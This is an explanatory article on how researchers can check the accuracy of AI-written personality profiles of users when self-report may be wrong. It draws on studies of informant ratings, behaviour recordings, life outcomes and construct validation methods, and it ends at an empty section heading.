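# Validating AI inferences about a person's traits and motives without trusting self-report

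## Psychological profiles written by AI and the usual way of checking them

An AI psychological profile is a set of AI-generated statements or scores about a person's traits, motives or states of mind. It can be based on chats with an assistant, social media posts, diaries or interview transcripts. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write such a profile without special training for the task if someone gives them a text and asks what its author is like. Employers, therapists, teachers and dating services already rely on other personality assessments, so it matters whether AI profiles are accurate.

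Suppose an assistant has processed several months of one user's chats. Its profile describes the user as disorganised, quick to take offence, and motivated in much of what they do by a wish for status. The user denies all three, and it is not obvious how to settle the disagreement. The user has far more to go on than the assistant, which has only some typed messages, but those messages are a record, and people forget much of what they do. A sister or a colleague might also have a view. Counting missed deadlines might help show whether the user is disorganised, but not whether they are after status.

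### Traits, motives and the people who rate them

"Disorganised" and "quick to take offence" are claims about traits, which are lasting tendencies to think, feel or act in a certain way. The wish for status is a motive, something a person wants either in general (such as achievement, power or closeness) or from a particular act. Motives are harder to check because people can do the same thing for different reasons. For example, one person might stay late at the office to impress the boss and another to avoid going home.

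Psychologists usually sort traits into the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). A disorganised person is low in conscientiousness. Someone who takes offence easily is probably low in agreeableness, high in neuroticism, or both. The Big Five has no separate dimension for wanting status.

The standard way to measure a trait is self-report, in which people answer questions about what they are like. *Personality Assessment*, a teaching module by Watson, describes how people rate themselves on a fixed set of items, such as how talkative, assertive, sociable, adventurous and energetic they are, and the psychologist adds up the ratings to get a score for extraversion. Psychologists call such tests "objective", but Watson points out that the word refers only to the scoring, which follows a key and needs no judgement.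 The answers can be as subjective as any other opinion.

Other people can fill in the same questionnaire about the person. An informant is someone who knows the person, such as a friend, relative or colleague. An observer is a stranger who has only limited material, such as a recorded interview. The criterion is what researchers compare a profile with to judge its accuracy. In research on AI profiles, it is mostly self-report.

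*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), for example, tested three language models on 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models predicted each speaker's Big Five scores, and the study treated the speaker's answers to a ten-item questionnaire as correct. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot assessed users' traits through a guided conversation. The researchers compared its scores with a fifty-item questionnaire and asked users whether the profile seemed accurate. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, each model answered personality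 questions as it predicted the speaker would, and the team compared the results with the speakers' self-ratings. They also tested whether the scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health, but their main measure of success was agreement with self-report.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

Researchers express this agreement as a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note by Karl Wuensch, converts r into the chance that two measures rank a random pair of people in the same order. Suppose Anna and Ben are picked at random, and the AI profile gives Anna the higher score for extraversion. If the profile has no relation to the questionnaire (r = 0), the chance that Anna also has the higher questionnaire score is 50%. That chance rises to 60% at r = .3 and about 70% at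 r = .6. For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at .40 in data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896, which means the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time.

The conversion is

share of pairs ranked correctly = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians, and it assumes that the two sets of scores together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions). A correlation describes a group. Even a high one leaves open whether the profile of a given user is right. It also takes no account of the general level of the scores: an assistant that marked everybody one point too low on conscientiousness would earn exactly the same r as one that got the level right.

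A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. *Quality of Data*, a chapter of the psychologist David Funder's textbook (W. W. Norton), illustrates the difference with a stopped clock, which is perfectly reliable but correct only twice a day. If an assistant produces the same profile every time it processes the same chats, that is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

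The best way to raise reliability is to average many measurements. Funder recalls a science teacher who had three classes measure the distance to a nearby school by laying down one-metre sticks. Individual measurements ranged from about 750 metres to more than 1,200. Each class took 35 measurements, and the class averages were 957, 959 and 956 metres. The pupils' errors were random, so they cancelled out. If every stick had been ten centimetres short, the three averages would have agreed just as well but all been wrong, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the measurements share. The same is true of mistakes shared by several sources.

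Questionnaires rely on the same principle, since each item is a small measurement of the trait. For n items whose answers correlate with one another at p on average, the reliability of the total score is

np / [1 + p(n − 1)]

If p, the average correlation between a trait's items, is .3, then a trait measured with two items, as in the ten-item questionnaire, has a reliability of .46, and a trait measured with ten, as in the fifty-item one, has a reliability of .81. The questionnaire score used to check an AI profile can therefore be a rough measurement too. Even an entirely accurate profile would not closely match a two-item score, because much of that score would be noise.

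Validity is the harder of the two to establish, because nobody can observe sociability directly. Funder follows the methodologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that psychologists treat such attributes as constructs, unseen things that explain what people can see, as gravity explains falling apples. To validate a test of sociability, a psychologist might give it to a group of people, ask their acquaintances how sociable they are, and count the parties they go to and their social media posts over a week. If the same people score high on all of these measures, each measure gains some credibility. By that standard, comparing a profile with one questionnaire only begins to validate it.

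### How self-report became the default

Part of the reason is cost. Other methods require researchers to recruit informants, look up records or observe behaviour, whereas a self-report study needs a questionnaire and some willing students. W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*, another chapter by Funder, says that psychologists have small budgets and self-report may be all they can get. It cites a 2006 count by the psychologist Simine Vazire, who found that 70% of the articles in one important personality journal relied on self-report. *The "g" in Faking* (2018) likewise says that self-report is used in selecting job applicants because it is easy and cheap.

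There are also better reasons to ask people about themselves. People are present in every situation of their own lives, while a colleague sees them at work and a flatmate at home. They also have access to their own fears, hopes and intentions, which others learn about only if the person reveals them. A few self-reports are even true by definition. For example, someone who thinks he has high self-esteem has it. Many psychologists therefore treated people as the best available experts on themselves, although schools of psychology disagreed. As Watson explains, humanistic theorists held that people have clear goals and that it makes sense to ask about them. Psychodynamic theorists held that people lack insight into their own motives, so asking them is of little use.

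Researchers also neglected the alternatives. Psychologists actively studied the accuracy of personality judgements from the 1930s until about 1955, then largely stopped for thirty years. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), Funder attributes this mainly to one problem. Researchers could only check a judgement against somebody else's judgement, and they had no way to decide which was right. Asking the person let research continue without solving this problem.

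Self-report has some validity, so the objection is to using it alone. Watson lists studies in which people's ratings of their own conscientiousness predicted their grades and job performance, and others in which self-rated personality predicted occupational attainment, divorce and mortality. Vazire and Carlson (2011), in *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves*, describe people's views of their own personalities as largely accurate, though with important omissions.

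### Where people go wrong about themselves

Some of the omissions come from a lack of information. A trait is a comparison between people, but in most situations people see only their own behaviour. In W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, Funder gives the example of a rude clerk at an airline counter. A passenger who shrugs and takes the boarding pass learns little from it. Someone further back in the queue who sees one passenger shrug and the next turn red and shout learns something about both. The passenger who shouted may believe that anyone would have done the same. Constant habits are especially hard to notice, and someone who has been grouchy for thirty years may no longer be aware of it. Some attributes lie outside the person. Vazire remarks in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* that how funny someone is depends on their behaviour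 and other people's reactions, regardless of how funny they think they are.

People also have a personal interest in the answer. Many describe themselves as kinder, cleverer or more honest than they are, and some err in the other direction. Funder cites research in which people knew which way their self-image was biased but still held it. People can also withhold information.

An honest and well-informed person can still give a misleading answer, because people use different standards of comparison. Watson calls this the reference group effect. Someone who works harder than most of his friends will rate himself as conscientious, even if he and his friends are all rather idle. The user in the opening example may feel quite orderly because the people in their office are less organized.

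People can also fake their answers, which becomes a problem when the result has consequences for them. In *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) had 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria answer the same Big Five items twice, first in a voluntary online study that didn't affect their application and then in the admission exam. Scores on all five traits were higher in the exam. Emotional stability rose most, from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, and agreeableness least, from 4.07 to 4.18.

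The rise was uneven, so it could change correlations, which an equal rise would not. Men, and applicants who did better on the intelligence tests, raised their emotional stability scores more than others. But together, the characteristics the team measured explained less than 7% of the differences in how much applicants' scores shifted, so a researcher could not use them to work out who had faked and correct the scores.

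The Austrian comparison, which starts from a low-stakes test, is better evidence of how much stakes change people's answers than a retest reported in an earlier edition of W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*. In that retest, only 5.2% of rejected applicants for a government job changed their scores, half for the better and half for the worse. This seems to contradict the Austrian result, but a job was at stake both times, so applicants who had presented themselves favourably the first time had every reason to do so again, and their scores would then have stayed the same.

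Volunteers in a study of AI profiles have little to gain from faking their answers, so the other weaknesses of self-report probably matter more. Faking would be a bigger concern if a company tested a hiring tool against its applicants' own answers.

### When the profile is right and the person is wrong

Suppose a user's true score on a five-point scale of orderliness is 2, but the user answers 4 in good faith. If self-report is the criterion, an assistant that infers 2 is marked wrong by two points, while one that takes the user's word and infers 4 gets a perfect score. The highest marks therefore go to the system that best reproduces how people see themselves, including their blind spots. A faithful copy of someone's self-image is useful for some purposes, but it is not the same as an accurate description of the person.

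Asking users whether the profile rings true does not solve this problem, because their answer is another self-report. Training a model on more data does not solve it either if the data are self-reports, because the model learns to predict the answers, including any distortions in them. *Choosing a "Source of Truth"* (2022), a thesis on personality assessment from language, observes that researchers had focused on new techniques, data sources and models and had paid little attention to the choice of criterion. More recent work acknowledges the problem. *The ChatGPTherapist is in*, an Open Forum article on a test of GPT-4, calls comparison with self-assessments useful but not foolproof and recommends adding trained human judges.

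When a user disputes an assistant's profile, the assistant may have noticed something the user hasn't, or it may have misread a joke or mistaken three bad weeks for a lasting trait. The disagreement shows that the profile, the self-report, or both are inaccurate, and finding out which requires other evidence.

Researchers can check a profile without assuming that self-report is accurate. They can ask informants or observers to rate the person, record what the person does, or collect life outcomes such as grades, jobs and arrests. They can also fit statistical models that treat every source as fallible, including the person. To test a claim about a motive, they can look for a situation in which the rival motives would lead the person to act differently.

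## When other people know a person better than the person does

The user in the opening example denies being disorganised, but a sister may agree with the assistant. She could be right, or she could be generalising from one chaotic Christmas. Before researchers use informants to check an AI profile, they need to know which traits informants judge well, and which of those they judge better than the person does. Personality psychologists have two main theories about this, which they have tested against recordings, test scores, grades and job performance.

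### The realistic accuracy model

Funder's realistic accuracy model (1995) explains how anyone judges a trait correctly. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) sets out its four steps. First, the person must do something that expresses the trait, such as losing a passport (relevance). The judge must be able to see or hear of it (availability), notice it (detection), and interpret it correctly, as a sign of disorganisation rather than a bad week (utilisation). All four steps must succeed, so even a perceptive colleague who has never seen the user's flat fails at the second step for anything that happens there.

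People judge themselves through the same four steps. They have the advantage at the first two, because they are always present and know their own thoughts. They can still fail at the third by overlooking a habit, or at the fourth by finding a flattering explanation for it.

Funder also listed what makes accuracy more likely: a good judge, a good target (someone who is easy to read), a good trait and good information. Psychologists have struggled to measure how good a judge or target someone is, so Connelly and Ones concentrated on traits and information. A good trait shows in behaviour and attracts little praise or blame. Extraversion meets both conditions. Emotional stability is harder to see because it is largely a matter of feelings, and people have reason to hide a lack of agreeableness.

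Good information depends more on closeness than on hours spent together. One of three meta-analyses by Connelly and Ones, which together drew on 263 samples and more than 44,000 people, compared informants' ratings with self-ratings. After correction for measurement error, roommates' ratings of openness correlated at .60 with the person's own, against .15 for people who lived in the same building. Work colleagues agreed with the person only slightly more than strangers did. Closeness need not mean affection, though. In a study of roommates who had not met before moving in together, agreement on most traits was modest after two weeks. By week 15 it had reached the usual level for friends, and how well the roommates got on made no difference.

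All of these figures measure agreement with the person's self-report, which may be wrong. To find out who judges better, researchers need a criterion that comes from neither the person nor the other judge.

### The self-other knowledge asymmetry model

Funder's model explains how a judgement can succeed, but not which of two disagreeing judges is more likely to be right. Vazire's self-other knowledge asymmetry model predicts this for each trait. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) sorts traits by observability, which is how much a trait shows on the outside, and evaluativeness, which is how desirable or undesirable it is. People should be better judges of their own less observable traits, because they feel their own worry while a friend has to infer it. Others should be better judges of highly evaluative traits, because people have much more at stake in their own intelligence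 than in a friend's.

| Trait | Position on the two dimensions | Who should judge it best |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, including anxiety and low self-esteem | Hard to observe | The person |
| Extraversion, including talkativeness and assertiveness | Easy to observe, fairly neutral | The person and others about equally |
| Intellect, including intelligence and creativity | Highly evaluative | Close others |
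| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | Fairly easy to observe, evaluative | Close others |

Vazire did not test the last row in 2010. Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues derived it from the model in *Unique predictive power of other‐rated personality* (2019).

The model's predictions are less firm than they look in a table. In the essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire argued that people who know us well are better placed than we are to judge overt behaviour such as assertiveness, yet counted a tie between self-ratings and others' ratings of assertiveness as consistent with the model. Psychologists also disagree about how to classify some traits. Luan and colleagues treat openness as highly visible, whereas Connelly and Ones class it as hard to see because it mostly concerns a person's thoughts. Openness is hard to classify partly because it covers both intellect, which people prize,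 and a taste for new experiences, which they mostly regard as a matter of interests. A researcher who can choose the classification after seeing the results can make the model fit many of them.

### Laboratory tests

Vazire's own test had 165 participants, who each rated themselves and were rated by four friends and up to four strangers. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks used to check these ratings. Participants took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion so that researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room in front of a camera and a stern experimenter. Coders later checked the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

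The results differed by trait. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, while friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two were equally accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness, and strangers' ratings of extraversion were as accurate as either.

The intelligence result carries particular weight because an IQ score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The anxiety result is also stronger than it first appears. The coders watched from outside, as friends do, which should have favoured the friends, but the participants were still more accurate. However, this result rests on a single stressful speech, and someone who is nervous on camera may usually be calm.

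Friends judged people's intelligence more accurately than the people themselves did, even though they exaggerated. In Vazire's research, friends and relatives consistently described people more favorably than the people described themselves. If every friend inflates a rating by the same amount, the ranking of participants stays the same and so does the correlation. Self-ratings were less useful because their errors were uneven, which changes the ranking. Vazire wrote in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their self-views on such traits had almost no relationship to reality. Friends' ratings can therefore help show whether an AI assistant has ranked users correctly, but they are a poor guide to whether it has described any one user too harshly.

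In earlier laboratory studies, too, other people judged a person more accurately than the person did. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reviews three of them. Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) found that informants' ratings correlated with coders' descriptions of videotaped behaviour at .44 on average, and self-ratings at .28. In John and Robins (1994), psychologists rated how people performed in a group management task. Participants' ratings of their peers agreed with the psychologists' ratings at .84, and their ratings of themselves at .58. Levesque and Kenny (1993) found that strangers who had met someone only briefly predicted extraverted behaviour better (.65) than the person did (.39).

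These gaps are large, but the first two studies used an outsider's judgement as the criterion. Peers and psychologists who watch the same meeting may both mistake a loud voice for leadership, which would inflate their agreement. People may also behave unusually in a laboratory, where they know that someone is watching and have not chosen the situation.

### Recording daily life

Vazire and Mehl wanted a criterion that came from ordinary life and did not depend on anyone's ratings. Eighty students wore an electronically activated recorder, a pocket-sized device with a small microphone, during their waking hours from a Friday afternoon to the following Tuesday night. It automatically recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and the students could not tell when it was running. Research assistants listened to about 300 usable recordings per student and noted what they heard in each one,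 such as talking, laughing, a television or a lecture. The team then calculated how often each student did each thing.

Before wearing the recorder, the students rated how much they did these things compared with the average person. Each student also named three people who knew them well, and 182 of these informants filled in the same questionnaire. Most were friends, parents or romantic partners, but two were former partners and one was a former friend.

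Vazire and Mehl found that self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate on average. Across the 20 behaviours that the recorder captured well enough, self-ratings and the informants' pooled ratings both had an average correlation of .26 with actual behaviour. The figure for a single friend's ratings was .23, so pooling explained little of the informants' accuracy. In a separate survey, 61 residents of Austin, Texas, expected people to be more accurate about themselves on all 25 behaviours, with laughing the only near tie.

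The averages hide some differences:

| Behaviour | Self-rating | Pooled informants |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |

The gaps for arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such gap. The result for arguing is especially fragile, because the assistants heard arguments in only 0.2% of recordings, or less than one recording per student. They heard students attending class in about 4% of recordings, or around a dozen per student. The sample is also small for this purpose. With 80 students, a correlation of .26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .04 to .45.

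The more dependable finding is that each side knew something the other did not. When Vazire and Mehl combined the two ratings to predict behaviour, the average correlation rose to .33, and both contributed equally. Psychologists call such a gain incremental validity. A profile that perfectly matched a student's questionnaire would therefore still lack information the student's friends could have supplied.

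Vazire and Mehl argue that the comparison did not favor informants over the students' self-ratings just because the assistants who coded the recordings were also outsiders. Informants draw on long acquaintance, whereas coders only record which sounds they hear. Many informants did not live nearby and had to extrapolate from how the student behaved at home. The students also had an advantage, since they could choose how to act during the four days. A more serious limitation is that a microphone easily picks up a television but cannot register kindness or reliability, which are closer to the traits a profile describes.

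Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, used the recorder again, with 87 people over two days and with ratings of the Big Five instead of single behaviours. Self-ratings and informants' ratings both showed some validity for most of the traits, and strangers' ratings did so for extraversion, but the effects were modest. Two days of recordings is a small sample of a person's life, and 87 people are too few to separate two judges whose accuracy differs by .1. The study therefore supports the use of informants but does little to settle who judges which traits better. *Self–Other Knowledge Asymmetry (SOKA) Model* (2020), a book chapter, covers later extensions of the model to moral behaviour and emotional experience, and maintains that the better judge varies by trait.

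### Grades and job performance

Self-ratings and informants' ratings predict daily behaviour equally well, but informants' ratings predict achievement better. Connelly and Ones's third meta-analysis covered studies in which someone else rated the person's personality and an independent source supplied the outcome. They excluded cases in which one supervisor had rated both an employee's personality and work, because a supervisor who likes someone may rate both too highly.

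The table gives their correlations between a single rating and the outcome, corrected for errors in measuring the outcome. The two self-rating figures for grades come from earlier meta-analyses, one by Hough and one by Poropat.

| Trait | Grades: one informant | Grades: self | Job performance: one informant | Job performance: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .41 | .25 or .18 | .29 | .20 |
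| Emotional stability | .27 | .22 or .00 | .17 | .11 |
| Openness | .18 | .14 or .08 | .22 | .04 |
| Agreeableness | .01 | .01 or .05 | .17 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .35 | .08 or −.02 | .11 | .11 |

Informants have the most consistent advantage in rating conscientiousness. By the conversion in the previous section, a correlation of .41 means that an informant's rating puts two random students in the right order 63% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for the students' own ratings. For job performance, the figures are 59% and 56%. Adding the person's own rating to one informant's barely improves the prediction of job performance, raising the correlation from .29 to .31.

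These comparisons call for caution because the informant figures rest on four to nine samples each, against as many as 239 for the self-ratings, and the two sets come from different people. In the job data, the margins of error for emotional stability and agreeableness overlap, so only openness and conscientiousness show a clear gap between informant ratings and self-ratings. The high figure for extraversion and grades is probably misleading. It came mainly from head teachers, referees and interviewers, while friends' and classmates' ratings of extraversion predicted grades far less well, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Connelly and Ones suspect that a student who is lively in front of the head teacher is showing ambition, which is part of conscientiousness. The head teacher may also know the student's marks.

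Informants' ratings were no better than self-ratings at predicting the impression people made on strangers. For extraversion, self-ratings predicted strangers' ratings at .33, and informants' ratings predicted them at .31. If self-flattery fully explained why informants did better on other outcomes, it should have made self-ratings worse predictors here too.

### Whether colleagues win because they see the workplace

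Informants may have predicted job performance better than the person did simply because most of them were colleagues, who had watched the person at work. Suppose a man is meticulous at work and careless at home. His colleagues rate how he behaves at work, while he rates his average behavior across both settings. Their ratings would predict his job performance better even if they understood his character no better than he did. If so, informants would offer little help in checking an AI profile, which is supposed to describe the person in general.

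In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* (2012), Connelly and Hülsheger collected personality ratings of 97 people from 291 raters, some of whom knew the person only outside work. Ratings from these outside acquaintances still predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. Connelly and Hülsheger then combined their data with earlier meta-analyses to see what colleagues knew that other raters did not. Except for openness, what only colleagues perceived added nothing to the prediction, which came from what raters of all kinds agreed on.

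This is good evidence against the workplace explanation, although the study was small (97 people) and friends do hear about one another's jobs. The exception is openness, which had the widest gap in the job data (.22 against .04) and is the only trait for which the colleagues' vantage point seems to explain part of their advantage.

### Health, military service and later life

Vazire and Mehl summarise several other studies that used outcomes nobody can easily fake. Oltmanns, Turkheimer and their colleagues asked military trainees and their peers about personality disorders, which often involve a lack of self-awareness. The peers' ratings improved on self-ratings in predicting who would leave the service early. Rohrbaugh and colleagues followed patients for four years after heart failure and found that spouses' ratings of how well the patients could cope helped predict survival even after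 accounting for the patients' own ratings. But spouses may partly have been judging how ill the patients looked, which is not a trait. Smith and colleagues found that hardening of the coronary arteries was associated with spouses' ratings of a patient's hostility but not with the patient's own ratings.

One informant may be too few. The clearest example is a 2015 study by Jackson and colleagues, described by Luan and colleagues, that compared friends' ratings of people with how long those people lived. A single friend's ratings did not predict longevity. The pooled ratings of three to eight friends predicted it better than self-ratings did, but the traits that predicted it were conscientiousness in men and agreeableness and emotional stability in women. This difference between the sexes could be real, or it could be a chance result of testing many combinations.

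Luan and colleagues followed 186 children from the Munich area. The children rated their own Big Five traits at 12 and 17. A parent and a best friend also rated them at 12, and both parents did at 17. At 29 the participants reported their education, income, relationships, mood and misdeeds. The team entered the self-rating and one other person's rating into the same model, so each coefficient below measures what one rating predicts with the other held constant.

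Mothers' ratings of openness at 17 predicted education at 29 with a coefficient of .55, compared with .11 for the teenagers' own ratings. For income, the figures were .42 and −.06. Parents who consider a child bright and curious may push that child towards university, which could help make their ratings accurate. That explanation works less well for best friends, whose ratings of openness at age 12 also predicted education, with a coefficient of .34.

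The result was the reverse for depression. Teenagers' own ratings of their neuroticism at 17 predicted depression twelve years later (.26), while their mothers' ratings added little (.02). For income, however, fathers' ratings of the teenagers' neuroticism at 17 predicted lower earnings (−.38), and the teenagers' own ratings did not (.03). Connelly and Ones's findings on emotional stability fit this pattern, since informants' ratings predicted grades and job performance at least as well as self-ratings did. People seem to be the best judges of their own neuroticism when the outcome is how they feel, but not necessarily when it is how their neuroticism affects their careers.

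Luan and colleagues read their results as support for Vazire's model, including its predictions for agreeableness, but their figures for that trait suggest otherwise. Across twelve comparisons on relationship satisfaction, secure attachment and moral transgressions, self-ratings made a significant contribution in seven and other people's ratings in two. One defence of their reading is that the participants reported all the outcomes themselves, which would favour the self-ratings if someone who likes to appear kind at 17 still likes to appear kind at 29. The defence is reasonable, but it means the study cannot count as evidence that other people judge this trait better.

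### Inner states

The same problem affects most of the evidence that people are the best judges of their own feelings. Vazire and Mehl cite a study in which Spain, Eaton and Funder had people report their emotions as they went about their lives. Self-ratings of extraversion predicted pleasant emotions better than informants' ratings did, and self-ratings of neuroticism were likewise better at predicting unpleasant ones. In another study, Shrauger and colleagues asked people and those close to them to predict events in the person's next six months, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that fell flat, and the person's own predictions were better. Both studies checked accuracy against the person's own reports, so any lasting bias in how people describe themselves would affect both their judgments and the reports used to check them, and would look like accuracy.

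Researchers can't fully escape this problem, because no instrument records sadness directly. The nervous speeches in Vazire's laboratory come closest to an independent check, and there self-reports were more accurate than other people's ratings. That result and people's access to their own feelings make it sensible to trust self-report more for moods and worries than for orderliness or intelligence, though the size of the advantage is unknown.

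### The informants' own biases

In most studies the person chooses their own informants, who are therefore rarely a random sample of the people who know them. Vazire and Mehl asked for a closest friend, a parent and a romantic partner, and 76% of those named replied. People tend to leave out anyone they have fallen out with, and friends who reply without payment are probably fond of the person, so the ratings are too kind. As the IQ study showed, kindness does little harm to a ranking if it is uniform, but some friends like the person more than others do, and this seems to matter most for ratings of agreeableness. Connelly and Ones found that informants had enough behaviour to observe when judging this trait, but had difficulty noticing and interpreting it. They suggest that how agreeable raters think someone is may depend on how much they like them.

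Connelly and Ones raise the possibility that closeness also biases informants' ratings towards the person's own misperceptions. A wife who has heard for twenty years that her husband is patient may come to believe it even if he isn't. Her ratings would then match his questionnaire answers because both contain the same error, and an AI profile that contradicted both could still be right. Using informants from different parts of the person's life gives some protection.

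Much of the disagreement between raters has more mundane causes. McCrae and colleagues interviewed couples in 1998 about items on which husbands' and wives' descriptions of the same person differed. Usually the spouses had understood the question differently or had different incidents in mind, and almost nobody reported deliberate faking. Errors of this kind are close to random, so averaging across raters reduces them. The formula for a questionnaire's reliability applies to raters as well as items. Informants in the recorder study agreed with one another at .32 on average, which means nine are needed to reach a reliability of .80. Connelly and Ones likewise recommend nine or ten for typical traits and informants, and five in the best case. Few studies of AI profiles could recruit that many for each user.

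### The size of the advantage

The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that informants judge conscientiousness and intellect better than the person does when the criterion is school, work or a test of ability. The best data are for conscientiousness, where a single informant's rating correlates more strongly with the outcome than the self-rating does, by about .1 for job performance and about .2 for grades. If the ratings were used to pick which of two people did better, the informant's would be right for three to eight more pairs in every hundred. More informants would widen the gap. Connelly and Ones estimate that the combined conscientiousness ratings of a very large number of colleagues would correlate .55 with job performance, which means ranking 68 pairs in a hundred correctly, although no study has assembled such a panel.

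Friends, relatives and roommates have this advantage, as do colleagues and classmates when the outcome concerns work or school respectively. Strangers are nearly as accurate only on extraversion, which nobody judges clearly better than anyone else. The person and those close to them are equally accurate about everyday behaviour, but each knows some things the other doesn't. It is still unclear who judges agreeableness better, and the person is the better source on their own moods and worries.

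How researchers should test a statement in an AI profile depends on the trait it describes. If the assistant calls a user disorganised and the user disagrees, the ratings of several friends and relatives should count for more than the user's denial. If it calls the user anxious, the user's own answer should count for more. Being quick to take offence involves both a feeling and behaviour that other people have to put up with, so neither source is enough alone. Researchers then need a way to combine the ratings without deciding in advance whose are correct.

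## Measuring accuracy when no source is the truth

Psychologists faced this problem with their own tests, and in the 1950s they proposed studying the pattern of agreement among several imperfect sources instead of trusting one of them. The methods that followed range from a table of correlations to formulas that estimate how closely each source follows the truth. All of them depend on assumptions about the sources' errors.

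### Validation without a trusted criterion

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. In their example, a researcher suspects that people who count the dots in a test drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. But counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the psychiatrist's ratings correlate with several such tests, the ratings and tests probably all measure something in common. There is then no reason to treat the ratings as the truth and the tests as approximations to it, and the same applies to a questionnaire and an AI profile.

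A test can become a better measure than the criterion first used to validate it. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why it worked. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for whatever had misled the teachers. An AI profile could in principle start by roughly agreeing with self-report and end up as the better measure.

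It would need other evidence for that. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to test a network of predictions, as in the first section's sociability example, and to rule out other explanations. In one of their invented examples, a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they're told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores also match fellow students' ratings of tenseness but barely correlate with career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Likewise, an AI score for disorganisation should predict missed deadlines and relatives' complaints, but it shouldn't simply track how carelessly someone types.

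The people who use a measure also have to agree on what the attribute means. If one researcher defines aggressiveness as assaulting others and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can support a test under one definition and count against it under the other. Before anyone can check whether a user is "quick to take offence", they need to know whether silent resentment counts.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists often use the term construct validity but seldom measure it as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

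### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two sources can agree about a trait without having detected it. A friend who likes someone may rate them highly on everything, and an AI assistant may do the same for a user who writes politely. Psychologists call this the halo effect. In an early example from 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices.

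*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to detect such effects. Every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate them. They put all the correlations in one table. The example below uses invented figures for orderliness and kindness, with the same-trait correlations in bold.

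| | Self: orderly | Self: kind | Friend: orderly | Friend: kind | AI: orderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: kind | .25 | | | | |
| Friend: orderly | **.40** | .10 | | | |
| Friend: kind | .15 | **.35** | .45 | | |
| AI: orderly | **.45** | .15 | **.30** | .10 | |
| AI: kind | .20 | **.30** | .15 | **.25** | .50 |

Campbell and Fiske's most basic requirement is that different sources agree about the same trait to a worthwhile degree. Here they do, with correlations of .25 to .45. These correlations must also be higher than those between different traits rated by different sources, which are .10 to .20. The AI's ratings meet this requirement too, so its orderliness score contains something specific to orderliness.

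A stricter test requires a score to correlate more highly with other sources' ratings of the same trait than with the same source's ratings of other traits. The AI fails because its scores for orderliness and kindness correlate at .50, while neither correlates above .45 with any other source's rating of the same trait. The friend's ratings also fail, and only the self-ratings pass. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever source rates them, but checking this takes at least three traits.

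Human raters often do badly on these tests. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, which measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. In a study of officers' leadership, agreement between officers and their subordinates exceeded the correlations between different characteristics for only one of 11 characteristics. An AI profile that fails the stricter requirement is therefore not unusual, but it still shouldn't present its scores as separate findings.

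The matrix is still useful when two sources share a general bias. If users and the AI both rate every trait too favorably, all the correlations between them rise together, and researchers can still see how far the same-trait correlations stand above the rest. The matrix is less useful when the sources share a mistake about one trait. Users who wrongly believe they are orderly, and say so in their chats, may raise the self-AI correlation for orderliness and leave the others almost unchanged, a pattern that researchers could mistake for accuracy.

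### Correcting for unreliability

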